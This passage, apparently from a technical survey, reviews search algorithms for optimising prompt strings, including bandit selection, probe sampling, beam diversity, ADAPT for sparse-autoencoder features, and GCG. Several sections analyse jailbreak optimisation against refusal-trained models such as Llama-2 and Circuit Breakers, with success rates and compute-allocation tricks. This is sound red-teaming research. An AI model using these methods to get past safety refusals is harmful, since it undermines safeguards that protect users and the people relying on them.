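| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Successive halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

All four beat the even split. UCB beat it by 5 to 8 points and successive halving by 1 to 5. Pryzant and colleagues had expected the opposite order, because the rejecting methods are in theory better at finding the best arm.

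The differences between the bandit methods may well be noise. Each score is an average of three runs tested on 150 examples, and a rate near 0.8 measured on 150 examples has a standard error of about three percentage points. The scores also take the maximum over the final beam. If that means the highest test score among the four final instructions, selection biases them upward, though presumably by a similar amount for every method.

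Performance on the test examples peaked after about three of the six rounds on every task. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the search had begun to fit its training examples too closely, or had got stuck.

Shi and colleagues object to UCB because it is designed to collect a high total score while it is still learning, whereas a prompt search only needs a good final choice. They therefore recommend bandit methods for fixed-budget best-arm identification, which maximise the chance of naming the best arm after a given number of pulls. These include successive halving and a newer method, continuously reject, which considers whether to drop a candidate after every evaluation.

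In experiments with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, these two methods beat the comparison methods by 3% to 16% on average, and ProTeGi reportedly improved when it used them. That conflicts with Pryzant and colleagues' own table. Keeping four candidates for another round of editing is a different task from choosing a single winner, which might explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper tests this.

Best-arm methods struggle when there are more candidates than evaluations, since some prompts then never get a score. Shi and colleagues address this by converting each prompt to an embedding, so that its score also informs the estimates for similar prompts. They report average gains of 16% to 45% over comparable methods, even with more prompts than evaluations. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes a similar method by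 Wu and colleagues (2024), which uses a neural network to predict from embeddings which sets of worked examples will help a model most. Sharing information this way might suit a token-by-token beam search, where the continuations of one parent differ only in their last token, but that token can change the loss steeply.

### Restricting the vocabulary

A search can also discard candidates before it evaluates them at all. The simplest filter removes tokens from the vocabulary in advance.

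Akinwande and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the names of the image categories and restricted their search to tokens whose next-token logits were within a set distance of the highest. Of the model's 32,000 tokens, 6,894 lay within three standard deviations, 1,361 within two and 185 within one. Since their search tries every permitted token at every position, the strictest filter cuts the number of evaluations by a factor of about 170. The filters raised the error only slightly, and the gap between the error on training images and on new images shrank. The smaller gap is expected from the formula above, because the logarithm of the number of possible strings halves when 185 tokens replace 32,000.

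Unlike BEAST's sampling, a fixed filter always excludes improbable tokens. If a low-loss string requires `lake` but the language model was conditioned on a text about cooking, the search can never use `lake`, even after `Mention the`, where it would be plausible. Image categories suit the filter because good descriptions of a photograph tend to use words related to it. For a target-forcing loss, a filter that keeps only likely tokens could remove most of the gibberish strings with the lowest losses, and the experiment with CLIP doesn't show how much this would raise the lowest loss found.

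### Letting a small model rank candidates for a large one

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a second model as the filter. They designed probe sampling for GCG, which spends most of its time computing the true losses of 512 shortlisted candidates per step. A small draft model can compute a loss for each of them much faster, but its ranking may differ from that of the target model. Probe sampling measures the difference at every step:

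1. The draft model computes a loss for all B candidates.
2. The target model computes the loss of a small random subset, the probe set.
3. The program compares the two models' rankings of the probe set and computes an agreement score α between 0 and 1.
4. It keeps the (1 − α) · B/R candidates with the lowest draft losses, or one if the formula gives less than one. R is a fixed setting.
5. The target model scores these, and the program returns the candidate with the lowest target loss among them and the probe set.

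For a probe set of m candidates, the agreement score is

α = 1 − 3 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's ranks under the two models. If the target model ranks four probes 1, 2, 3, 4 and the draft model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and α is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. With B = 512 and R = 8, the program keeps six candidates. If the draft ranking is exactly reversed, α is 0 and it keeps 64.

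Zhao and colleagues say a score near 0 means little agreement, but the formula gives 0 only when the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated rankings score about 0.5. Therefore, if the draft model's losses were unrelated to the target's, the program would still discard all but 32 of the 512 candidates, and the best one would be among those 32 only one time in 16.

The table shows results with GPT-2 as the draft model and Llama-2-7B-chat as the target, on 100 requests that the target should refuse. A response counted as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrase. FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as individual additions and multiplications. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding simulated annealing to each method.

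| Method | Time per step | FLOPs per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.2 s | 202 trillion | 69% |
| GCG with annealing | 2.7 s | 51 trillion | 68% |
| Probe sampling | 2.6 s | 41 trillion | 81% |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 1.6 s | 32 trillion | 74% |

Probe sampling made each step 3.5 times as fast, and all methods ran for 500 steps. The headline speed-up of 5.6 includes annealing, which gives 3.4 on its own. On Vicuna-7B, probe sampling alone gave a speed-up of 2.1. It also sped up searches for harmless prompts. AutoPrompt, a gradient-based method tested on sentiment and inference tasks, ran 1.8 times as fast, and APE, in which a language model writes the candidate instructions, ran 1.8 to 3.0 times as fast.

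Surprisingly, the method succeeds more often even though it ignores most candidates. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the filter helps by adding randomness to a greedy search, but they did not compare it with a version of GCG that has an equal amount of plain noise. AdvPrompterOpt seeks the same benefit by drawing its survivors at random.

The filter can lower the success rate if it is too strict or the draft model is unsuitable. In another comparison on the same target, the success rate was 85% with R = 8 but 60% with R = 64, which leaves at most eight candidates. With Flan-T5 as the draft model, the success rate was 57%, compared with 69% for plain GCG and 91% with a shortened version of LLaMA as the draft model.

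Extra evaluations can't repair this kind of mistake, because a draft model that ranks a string too low will do so every time. Noise in a sampled loss does average out, so a candidate that looked bad on four inputs can recover on forty. Beam search also makes the agreement between the two models harder to estimate. All GCG candidates in one step differ from the same string in a single token, and Zhao and colleagues rely on this when they infer the agreement on 512 candidates from a few. Candidates in a beam descend from several parents, and the two models might agree about the continuations of one parent and disagree about those of another.

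### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

A search for a string that produces some behaviour can use computation to improve the string or to sample more responses to the current one. Suppose the aim is to get at least one response that describes a lake, and the current string produces one with probability 0.02. A hundred independent responses will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. More search might find a string that produces one with probability 0.05, but that is still far below 0.87 if only one response is sampled.

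Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, study this choice for requests that a model should refuse. They treat it as a problem of dividing a fixed number of FLOPs:

choose the number of search steps T and the samples n₁, …, n_T after each step to maximise the highest harm score of any response, subject to Σₜ (cost of step t + cost of its nₜ samples) ≤ budget

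They estimate that one step of BEAST takes about as much compute as sampling 45 responses of 256 tokens, and one step of GCG about as much as sampling 92. A 40-step BEAST run therefore takes about as much compute as sampling 1,800 responses, but the usual test afterwards uses only one.

They ran five existing methods, including BEAST and GCG, on 100 requests and four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They stored the string from every step and sampled many responses to each, so they could later work out what any division of the budget would have achieved. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. The table shows how often at least one response succeeded.

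| Model | BEAST, 1 response | BEAST, 50 responses | GCG, 1 response | GCG, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 9% | 27% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 52% | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper refusal training | 0% | 4% | 6% | 37% |

At equal FLOPs, moving computation from search to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It matched the usual procedure's success with up to a hundred times fewer FLOPs, and sampling 100 to 200 responses required the fewest. Taking all the samples at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the steps. The number of responses can also change which model looks more robust. Against GCG, Gemma 3 1B did better than Llama 3.1 8B with one response but worse with 50.

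Sampling does so well partly because some of the searches barely improve their strings. Beyer and colleagues compared the string from each step with the one from the first step, sampling the same number of responses for both. GCG's strings became consistently more effective, but BEAST's did so on only one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. Even on that model, sampling 100 responses to the request with no string added succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 52% for 50 responses after a BEAST search.

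These success rates are maxima over many responses, so they can suffer from selection bias. The best of 50 responses is a fair measure of whether the model ever produces a certain response, because the model did write it. But the judge's scores are estimates, and the highest of 50 can be high because the judge made a mistake. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that the judge had marked as successes. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from the usual single-response test and 54% of those that were the only success in a batch. The judge was therefore not very reliable even on single responses, and repeated sampling made it only slightly less so.

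Their correction for these errors barely changes the results for 50 responses. For BEAST on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowers the result from 52% to 50%, because most successful batches contain several responses that the judge accepted, and these are unlikely to all be mistakes. The correction assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the judge misreads the same kind of answer every time, several accepted responses are hardly better evidence than one, and the true figure is lower. The corrected figures for single responses also don't match the stated 59%. In the same example, they fall from 21% to 17%, which corresponds to a judge that is right about 80% of the time.

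The hundredfold reduction is in FLOPs, and Beyer and colleagues note that reducing time by the same factor requires generating many responses at once. They tested only schedules fixed in advance. A search could instead sample a few responses after each step and use the estimated success probability to decide whether to continue, but that estimate would be noisy. With ten responses and a true success probability of 0.02, all ten would fail 82% of the time.

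## Starting points and keeping the beam diverse

The starting point affects which strings a search can reach with a limited number of evaluations. A beam search usually starts from an empty string. A substitution search replaces tokens in a complete string, so it has to start with n tokens. Researchers use random tokens, text sampled from a model, or a string that already has a low loss. A beam search can also start from such strings if it inserts tokens into them or adds tokens to the end.

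### Four kinds of start

Starting from an empty string doesn't commit the search to any particular wording, but it makes the first round very important. In BEAST, every string the search evaluates begins with one of the 15 unscored first tokens.

Substitution searches usually start from random tokens, but they can also start from a constant filler. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) uses GCG to find 20 tokens that, when placed between a passage and a question, make a model give the answer in the passage. Every search starts from the letter x repeated twenty times. With a constant start, any difference between two runs on the same problem must come from random draws during the search.

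Random tokens make very improbable text. If tokens are drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 32,000, their average negative log-probability is at least log 32,000 = 10.4 under any model. For ordinary text, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, measured an average of 3.7 per token on 12-token excerpts from a large text collection. With a fluency penalty of weight 0.5, a random start therefore has an average penalty of at least 5.2, compared with about 1.9 for ordinary text.

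Text sampled from the model avoids this disadvantage and takes little compute to generate. But the sampling doesn't use the loss, so the text may be unrelated to the goal.

A starting string that already has a low loss is harder to improve. *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (2023) describes a search that begins with a good human-written prompt, keeps a pool of the best versions, and repeatedly rewrites one sentence of a randomly chosen version. Most changes in the first few rounds made the prompt worse. But a poor start can lead to a worse final result. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) reports that its method, in which a language model revises instructions, recovered from misleading or irrelevant starts but ended with worse instructions than when it started from a helpful one.

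If no good starting string is available, a search can use part of its budget to produce one. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, a route or a prompt to raise its score. In these systems, the median score of the first 15 attempts predicted the best final score well. They then used part of each budget to generate independent revisions of the same first attempt, and started the step-by-step search from the 15 best. When enough budget was left for the second phase, this worked better than using the whole budget on either phase alone. Three published systems improved by 2% to 21% when started from the single best early attempt. These systems rewrite whole solutions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a search that changes one token at a time.

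### How a beam collapses into near-copies

Each string in a beam extends one string from the round before, so the beam has a family tree. Suppose the losses carried no information and a search with b = k = 15 kept 15 of its 225 candidates at random. On average, only about ten of the 15 parents would have a continuation in the new beam. Two survivors would share a parent with probability 14/224, or one in 16. The standard model of random family trees, called the coalescent, then gives

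2 × (1 − 1/15) × 16 ≈ 30 rounds

until all 15 strings descend from a single ancestor. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) proves that the family trees in sequential Monte Carlo approach this model as the number of strings grows, under fairly mild conditions.

Real beams can collapse much faster, because strings with the same parent differ only in their last token, so their losses are often similar. If one parent is clearly better than the rest, its 15 continuations can fill the beam in one round, as the two continuations of `Mention` did in the earlier example.

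Longer strings don't keep the beam diverse. For particle filters, the early form of sequential Monte Carlo, *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) proves that the expected number of rounds back to a common ancestor is at most a constant times b log b, where b is the beam width, provided that the weights cannot vary too much. This bound does not depend on the length of the strings. Doubling the beam width from 15 to 30 raises b log b by a factor of 2.5, so a wider beam can stay diverse for longer, but in a long enough search the strings still end up differing only in their later tokens. The theorem assumes random selection, so it does not cover BEAST, which always keeps the strings with the lowest losses.

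When the beam collapses, the search uses all its evaluations on variants of one string. If that string starts badly, a search that only appends tokens can't fix the beginning.

Exact duplicates are easier to deal with. BEAST never produces them, but a search that inserts tokens can, because different insertions may lead to the same string. Removing duplicates is not enough, however. In *MindRec* (2025), a recommendation system that uses beam search, most of the sequences in the beam were identical or nearly so, and widening the beam barely improved accuracy. Excluding exact duplicates helped but left the near-copies, so the final version penalises each sequence by its largest overlap with those already chosen.

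### Limits, groups and restarts

The most direct remedy is to limit how many continuations the beam keeps from each parent. Suppose the beam holds three strings. One parent has continuations with losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another has continuations with losses of 2.5, 2.9 and 3.4. An ordinary beam search keeps all three from the first parent. With a limit of two per parent, it keeps those with losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5.

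*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit. It ranks each parent's continuations and penalises each in proportion to its rank. With a penalty of 0.3 per rank, the losses above become 2.3, 2.7 and 3.1 for one parent and 2.8, 3.5 and 4.3 for the other, so the same three strings survive as with the limit. If the second parent's best continuation had a loss of 4.0, the penalty would let the first parent fill the beam, whereas the limit would still keep the second parent's worse string.

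Limiting the number of children kept per parent delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If at most three are kept per parent, 15 strings must have at least five parents. Those five could come from only two parents, and those two from one, so all 15 strings could descend from a single string three rounds earlier.

If a search divides its beam into three groups that never compete, at least three lines of descent last to the end. The groups must differ in some way, because, as *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) points out, groups that run the same deterministic search would return identical strings. That method's penalty on repeating other groups' tokens keeps the groups different, and so do different first tokens or random proposals. The drawback is that a group with a hopeless beginning still uses a third of the evaluations.

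A restart discards most of the current strings and continues from something else. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), by Thompson and colleagues, keeps strings for different fluency weights. Every 30 rounds it picks one of these weights at random, keeps the best string for that weight and removes the others. All later strings descend from the kept string, so the restart reduces variety at first. Within ten rounds, the new strings were typically much better than the kept string at every level of fluency.

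Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found in *ContextBench* that EPO often got stuck even with restarts of this kind. Some improvements require changing several tokens together, and each change on its own makes the string worse. They therefore bring in text from another model during the search. In one version, GPT-4o writes new candidates based on the current ones every 50 rounds. In another, a gap-filling model rewrites much of the string every 15 rounds but keeps the tokens that activate the feature most. Among reasonably fluent strings, the gap-filling version reached a higher value than plain EPO on 60% of features and a lower one on 37%.

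More variety does not always produce better strings. Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017), in *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, saw that most partial translations in a beam shared the same earlier words, and allowed each partial translation at most three continuations. Translation quality stayed the same. Thompson and colleagues let one string fill several places in EPO's population, and report that forbidding this made the results substantially worse.

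Sakarvadia and colleagues tested five rules for rejecting solutions that were too similar to those already kept. The rules generally increased variety, but of the 25 average scores in their main results (five rules on five tasks), only one was higher than the score without a rule, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Searches with good early solutions sometimes did worse when a rule forced them to explore. Variety helps when the search has settled on a bad beginning, which it usually can't detect. A target-forcing or activation loss may be a worse guide to unfinished strings than translation probability, which would make variety more useful with those losses, but neither experiment tests this.

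### How ADAPT starts

ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, combines a beam-search start with separate groups. It searches for text that activates a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each feature is one entry in the wide layer of a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) explains that these autoencoders apply a learned threshold to each entry, so only a few features are active at any token. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and three strings reach 0.4, 1.9 and 2.5 before thresholding. The feature's values are then 0, 0 and 2.5, so a search that uses these values ranks the first two strings equally. For a rare feature, almost all random strings may tie at zero, which makes a good starting point especially valuable.

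The beam-search start has these steps:

1. Take a large number of single tokens as the first strings (the setting is 5,000) and give each of three groups its own set.
2. For each string in a group, try 32 new tokens, either at the end or at a random place in the middle. Sample each from the model's predictions for that place.
3. Keep the 30 strings in the group with the highest feature values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then pass on the best strings of any length, each marked with its group.

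The table shows why insertions help when the search measures the feature at the last token. Its invented values are for a feature that responds to `lake`, and responds more strongly when the text before it is about winter.

| Change to `the lake` | New string | Token where the search reads the feature | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `the lake` | `lake` | 5.0 |
| Append `is` | `the lake is` | `is` | 0.0 |
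| Append `lake` | `the lake lake` | `lake` | 5.2 |
| Insert `frozen` | `the frozen lake` | `lake` | 7.0 |

Appending a second `lake` gains much less than inserting `frozen`. The model predicts the token for the gap using only the tokens before it, so an inserted token may fit badly with what follows. But the search scores the whole string before deciding whether to keep the insertion.

Another solution is to change the objective, as Graham and colleagues do by maximising the highest value at any position in the string. In a model that reads from left to right, appending a token doesn't change the earlier activations, so it can't lower that maximum. The insertions in ADAPT therefore address a problem with the last-position objective, not with beam search in general.

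### Reserved places for each group

After starting with beam search, ADAPT refines the strings for 25 rounds. In each round it replaces tokens either with candidates shortlisted by gradients, as in GCG, or with samples from the model's predictions, choosing between the two with equal probability. In the sampling rounds, it inserts tokens into strings that are still shorter than ten tokens.

The population normally has ten places. Each of the three groups has two reserved for its best strings so far. The other four are free and go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best. No group may take more than twice its proportional share of the free places, which here means at most two. The number of free places rises to 14 before a sampling round, which takes less compute because it needs no gradients.

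The table shows one selection for ten places, with invented values and no fluency penalty. Higher values are better.

| Group | Previous best | New candidates | Kept by overall value | Kept by ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 21, 20.8, 20.6, 20.5, 20.3, 20.1 | all six | 21, 20.8, 20.6 |
| B | 12 | 15, 14, 13.5, 12.5 | all four | 15, 14, 13.5 |
| C | 5 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | none | all four |

A ranking by value alone would eliminate group C, although its best string has just improved from 5 to 9. ADAPT gives C the most places because C is improving fastest. If C levels off at 10, the evaluations used on it will have been wasted. The user can also set a round after which the groups merge and strings are ranked by value alone.

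### The benchmark on 486 features

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers spread through the model's 26. They chose features that differed in three properties taken from Graham and colleagues: how often the feature is active, how many different words activate it, and how concentrated its activity is on one token. For example, a feature with values of 0, 8, 2 and 0 on the four tokens of a text has a concentration of 8/10 = 0.8.

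| | GCG | BEAST | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 50 | 10 | 50 | 25, after the beam-search start |
| Tokens per string | 10 | 10 | 8–15 | 10 |
| Strings kept | 6 | 128 | 6 | 10 or 20, in three groups |
| Candidate setting | 32 | 32 per string | 32 | 32 |
| Uses gradients | yes | no | yes | in about half the rounds |

They report that a run took about 80 seconds on one NVIDIA A40 GPU but don't give separate times for the four methods, so the benchmark doesn't show that ADAPT was better for the same amount of computation.

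ADAPT reached a higher feature value than GCG on 70.4% of the features, BEAST on 84.0% and EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4%, while BEAST and EPO were almost even. With 486 features, these percentages have standard errors of about two points, so GCG's lead over BEAST is probably real but modest.

The averages do not show how the results differed between layers. Cardoso and colleagues compared features with different scales by dividing each value by the highest value the feature reached in a large collection of ordinary text. By this measure, GCG was the best of the three older methods in the early layers but weakened in later ones, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last layers. GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different features. ADAPT, which combines elements of both, matched or beat every other method in all six layers.

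The comparison with EPO only weakly supports the use of independent groups. GCG's six strings developed separately, and the best one was used for the benchmark, whereas EPO's six strings competed for places and soon became variants of one another. But EPO also gave up some activation for fluency, and fluency did not count in the benchmark. In Graham and colleagues' benchmark, which included only reasonably fluent strings, EPO beat GCG on 92% of features.

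Cardoso and colleagues also tuned their own method. They designed ADAPT around failures they had seen when applying GCG to this kind of problem, while the other methods ran with settings based on their authors' defaults. BEAST was at a particular disadvantage because it can only append tokens and the benchmark measured each feature at the last token. They didn't test ADAPT with individual components removed, so the results don't show how much of its lead comes from the beam-search start, the insertions, the groups or the mixture of replacement methods.

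### Good starts and lucky runs

Cardoso and colleagues ran a separate experiment to measure how much the starting string matters for GCG. From the six starting strings in the main benchmark, they picked the one with the best average result, which was text written by the model, and the one with the worst, which was a string of random tokens. They then ran GCG three times from each on 50 features from the last three layers, chosen to include more of the difficult ones.

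The model-written start did better in 62% of configurations. But three runs from the same start often gave very different results. The median gap between the best and worst run was 0.20 times the reference activation, which is the highest activation in ordinary text.

Cardoso and colleagues call the advantage of the model-written start consistent, which seems too strong. If each feature counts as one configuration, 62% is 31 out of 50, and 50 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 31 heads about 6% of the time. The experiment also compares just two strings, picked because they were the extremes of six. It suggests that this text was a better start than this random string, but another sampled text might do worse than another random string.

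If results from the same start are roughly normally distributed, a typical gap of 0.20 across three runs means a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of three runs would then be about 0.11 above the average run, and the best of six about 0.16 above it. Repeating the search can therefore gain a lot, although each repetition takes as much compute as the first run. Cardoso and colleagues don't report the average advantage of the better start, so we can't tell whether a better start or a few more attempts would help more.

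Thompson and colleagues saw even larger differences when they ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of another model, Pythia-12B. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Each run had its own random start and random replacements, so either could have caused the spread. Separating the two effects would require many starting strings of each kind and several runs from every string.

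## Searches that replace tokens instead of appending them

A substitution search can correct a bad beginning because it can replace the token at any position. These searches grew out of work on text classifiers, and some of the earliest used a beam.

### From single characters to GCG

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to change a few characters in a news item so that a classifier assigned it to the wrong topic. They estimated the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient. If position i holds token a, replacing it with token v changes the loss by approximately

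ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ(v) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a) = (e_v − e_a) · ∇L

Here xᵢ(v) is entry v of the one-hot vector at position i, e_v and e_a are the two tokens' embeddings, and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. If the derivative is 0.3 for the current token `weather` and −1.1 for `lake`, the estimated change is −1.4. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every token at every position. (In HotFlip the tokens are characters, and the search looks for the largest increase because it wants the classifier to fail.)

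HotFlip combines several replacements with a beam search. At each step it computes a new gradient for every text in the beam and ranks sequences of replacements by the sum of their estimated changes in loss. For five replacements in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70 and a beam width of 10, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Computing every loss exactly would take about 700,000 forward passes. With a width of 10, the search made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. A greedy search did worse, especially when the wrong answer had to be confident.

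Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that change a model's prediction on any input. Their search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and updates the positions from left to right. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for each string in the beam, computes the true losses and keeps the best b strings. This resembles BEAST, except that the later positions are already filled, so the search always scores complete strings and can return to the first position for another sweep.

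Scoring more candidates greatly improved the results even with a beam width of 1, so the token estimated to be best often was not. A wider beam helped substantially for models that answer questions about a passage, but made little or no difference for classifiers.

The next method in this line, *AutoPrompt*, keeps a single string. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it to find out what models had already learned about ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with the strings AutoPrompt found, and 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. AutoPrompt draws up its shortlist on one batch of examples, scores it on another, and chooses the final string on reserved data, which limits the selection bias described earlier.

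*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG, which also keeps one string. GCG scores replacements at many positions and then chooses among them, while AutoPrompt picks a position first and scores replacements only there.

### One iteration of GCG

Take the earlier example, in which the fixed text is "Describe the view." and the target is "The lake is calm". The current string is `Mention the weather`, with a loss of 4.4. One iteration has these steps:

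1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current string to estimate the effect of every possible replacement.
2. Shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimates at each position.
3. Create each candidate by picking a position at random and replacing its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the true loss of every candidate.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current string.

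With four candidates and invented numbers, the result might be:

| Replacement | Estimated change | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Mention` → `Repeat` | −0.9 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| `the` → `calm` | −1.6 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| `weather` → `boat` | −2.2 | 4.9 | +0.5 |
| `weather` → `lake` | −1.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 |

The search continues from `Mention the lake`. A search that relied only on the estimates would have chosen `boat` and raised the loss. The next iteration can still replace `Mention` with `Repeat`, but it has to recompute the effect on the loss, which may have changed now that the string contains `lake`.

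Zou and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens, shortlists of 256 tokens per position and 512 candidates per iteration. The shortlists hold 5,120 replacements, about 0.8% of the 640,000 possible with a vocabulary of 32,000. Each shortlisted replacement has roughly a 10% chance of being among an iteration's candidates.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compares GCG with AutoPrompt on 100 target strings, using the same number of candidates per iteration. On Vicuna-7B, GCG reached a loss of 0.1 and made the model produce the exact target in 88% of cases, compared with 0.5 and 25% for AutoPrompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, the results were 0.3 and 57% for GCG, and 0.9 and 3% for AutoPrompt. As described, AutoPrompt changes one position per iteration and chooses from a shortlist of 256 tokens, so it has only 256 different candidates. Unless the version tested worked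 differently, at least half of its 512 evaluations per iteration were repeats, which may explain part of the gap.

Concentrating evaluations on one position can work if the search chooses the position well. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, try one random replacement at every position, then use the remaining evaluations at the position where the loss fell most. They report that this needs about half as many evaluations as GCG's method of spreading them across positions.

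### Keeping one string, a buffer or a population

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, describe all of these methods as a loop that takes the current string or strings, mutates them, scores the results and selects which to keep. Beam search fits this description too. In BEAST, the mutation appends a token, and the strings kept are the beam. GCG can change the token at any position but has a beam width of 1.

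The nine two-token strings from the first section show what can go wrong when a search retains only one string. Their losses were:

| First token | followed by `a` | followed by `b` | followed by `c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| `b` | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| `c` | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

A search can try every replacement of a single token and move to the best resulting string as long as the loss falls. From `ab`, this search moves to `bb` and then to `bc`, where it stops with a loss of 1.9. The best string, `ca`, differs from `bc` in both positions, and changing only one token of `bc` raises the loss. From `aa`, the same search reaches `ca` in one step. Of the nine possible starts, five lead to `ca` and four to `bc`.

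GCG doesn't stop at `bc`, because it always moves to its best candidate, even if the current string has a lower loss. If `ba` were the only candidate sampled, GCG would move to it, with a loss of 3.3, and could then reach `ca`. But it can also lose a good string this way. Thompson and Sklar found that the loss sometimes rose when an iteration tried only poor replacements, and they prevented this with a buffer taken from Hayase and colleagues.

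The buffer holds the best strings that the search has scored but not yet expanded. At each iteration the search removes the best one, tries replacements in it, and adds the results if they are better than the worst string in the buffer. Starting from `ab` with a buffer of two, and trying every replacement, it would next expand `bb` and then `bc`. Since `bc` leads to nothing better, it would turn to `aa`, which is still in the buffer, and find `ca`. A beam search, by contrast, expands all its strings in every round. (The pseudocode that Hayase and colleagues print never removes the string it has expanded, so it would keep returning to `bc`. Their description in words, and that of Thompson and Sklar, does remove it.)

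Hayase and colleagues introduced the buffer mainly to save money. They searched against a hosted model, where finding the probability of each target token took separate paid requests. The loss is a sum of non-negative terms, so the search can abandon a candidate once its partial sum exceeds the worst loss in the buffer. If that loss is 4.0 and the first two target tokens contribute 2.5 and 1.8, the search can skip the requests for the remaining tokens. The partial sum is a lower bound on the candidate's loss because the string is already complete. Abandoning candidates early cut the cost by about 30%. Someone with the weights would save little, since one forward pass gives all the target's probabilities.

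They also replaced GCG's gradient with a second model, which runs locally. Each iteration generates 8,192 variants of the best string, each with one random token change, computes their losses with the local model, and sends the 32 best to the hosted model. Probe sampling filters candidates in a similar way, but it also measures how well the two models agree.

Each string in EPO's population is the best found so far for its own fluency weight λ. As Cardoso and colleagues write it, that string has the highest value of

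f(x) − λ · H(x)

where f is the feature's value and H is the average negative log-probability per token from the fluency penalty. In the following example, the highest score for each weight is in bold.

| String | f | H | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.0 | **9.1** | 1.0 | −17.0 |
| B | 7 | 5.0 | 6.5 | **2.0** | −8.0 |
| C | 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | **−5.0** |
| D | 5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.8 | −7.6 |

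One run returns A, B and C, so the user can choose between them afterwards. It leaves out D, although no other string beats D on both measures. B scores higher than D for weights below 2.5, and C scores higher than D for weights above about 0.83. These ranges cover every weight, so D never has the highest score. A population built from weighted sums can therefore leave out reasonable compromises.

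A fluency penalty might also help a search by steering it away from gibberish that is hard to improve. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 features by adding a penalty to GCG, with weights from 0.3 to 9. Larger weights led to lower feature values across the whole set, so in this test the penalty only made the search harder.

### Random search and continuous relaxation

Random search replaces one or more tokens at random, computes the loss and keeps the new string if the loss is lower. This works as long as improvements are common. If 1% of replacements lower the loss, 512 random candidates contain about five improvements. If the share falls to 1 in 10,000, as it might late in a search, a batch of 512 contains an improvement only about 5% of the time. The method needs only the loss, so it also suits models that return only text.

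Continuous relaxation lets each position hold any point in the embedding space, so that the search can take small steps, and then converts these points into tokens. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, used it to find four-token prompts that make an image generator draw a dog without any dog-related words. They convert each point to the nearest permitted token before computing the loss, so they only score strings of real tokens. The disadvantage is that many steps leave the tokens unchanged. With one-dimensional embeddings at 0, 1 and 4, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 still gives the token at 0, and moving on to 0.6 switches to the token at 1. Maus, Wong and colleagues designed the approach for models that they can only query, so it uses no gradients. One of their methods, Square Attack, is a random search that changes about a tenth of the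 coordinates and keeps the best result.

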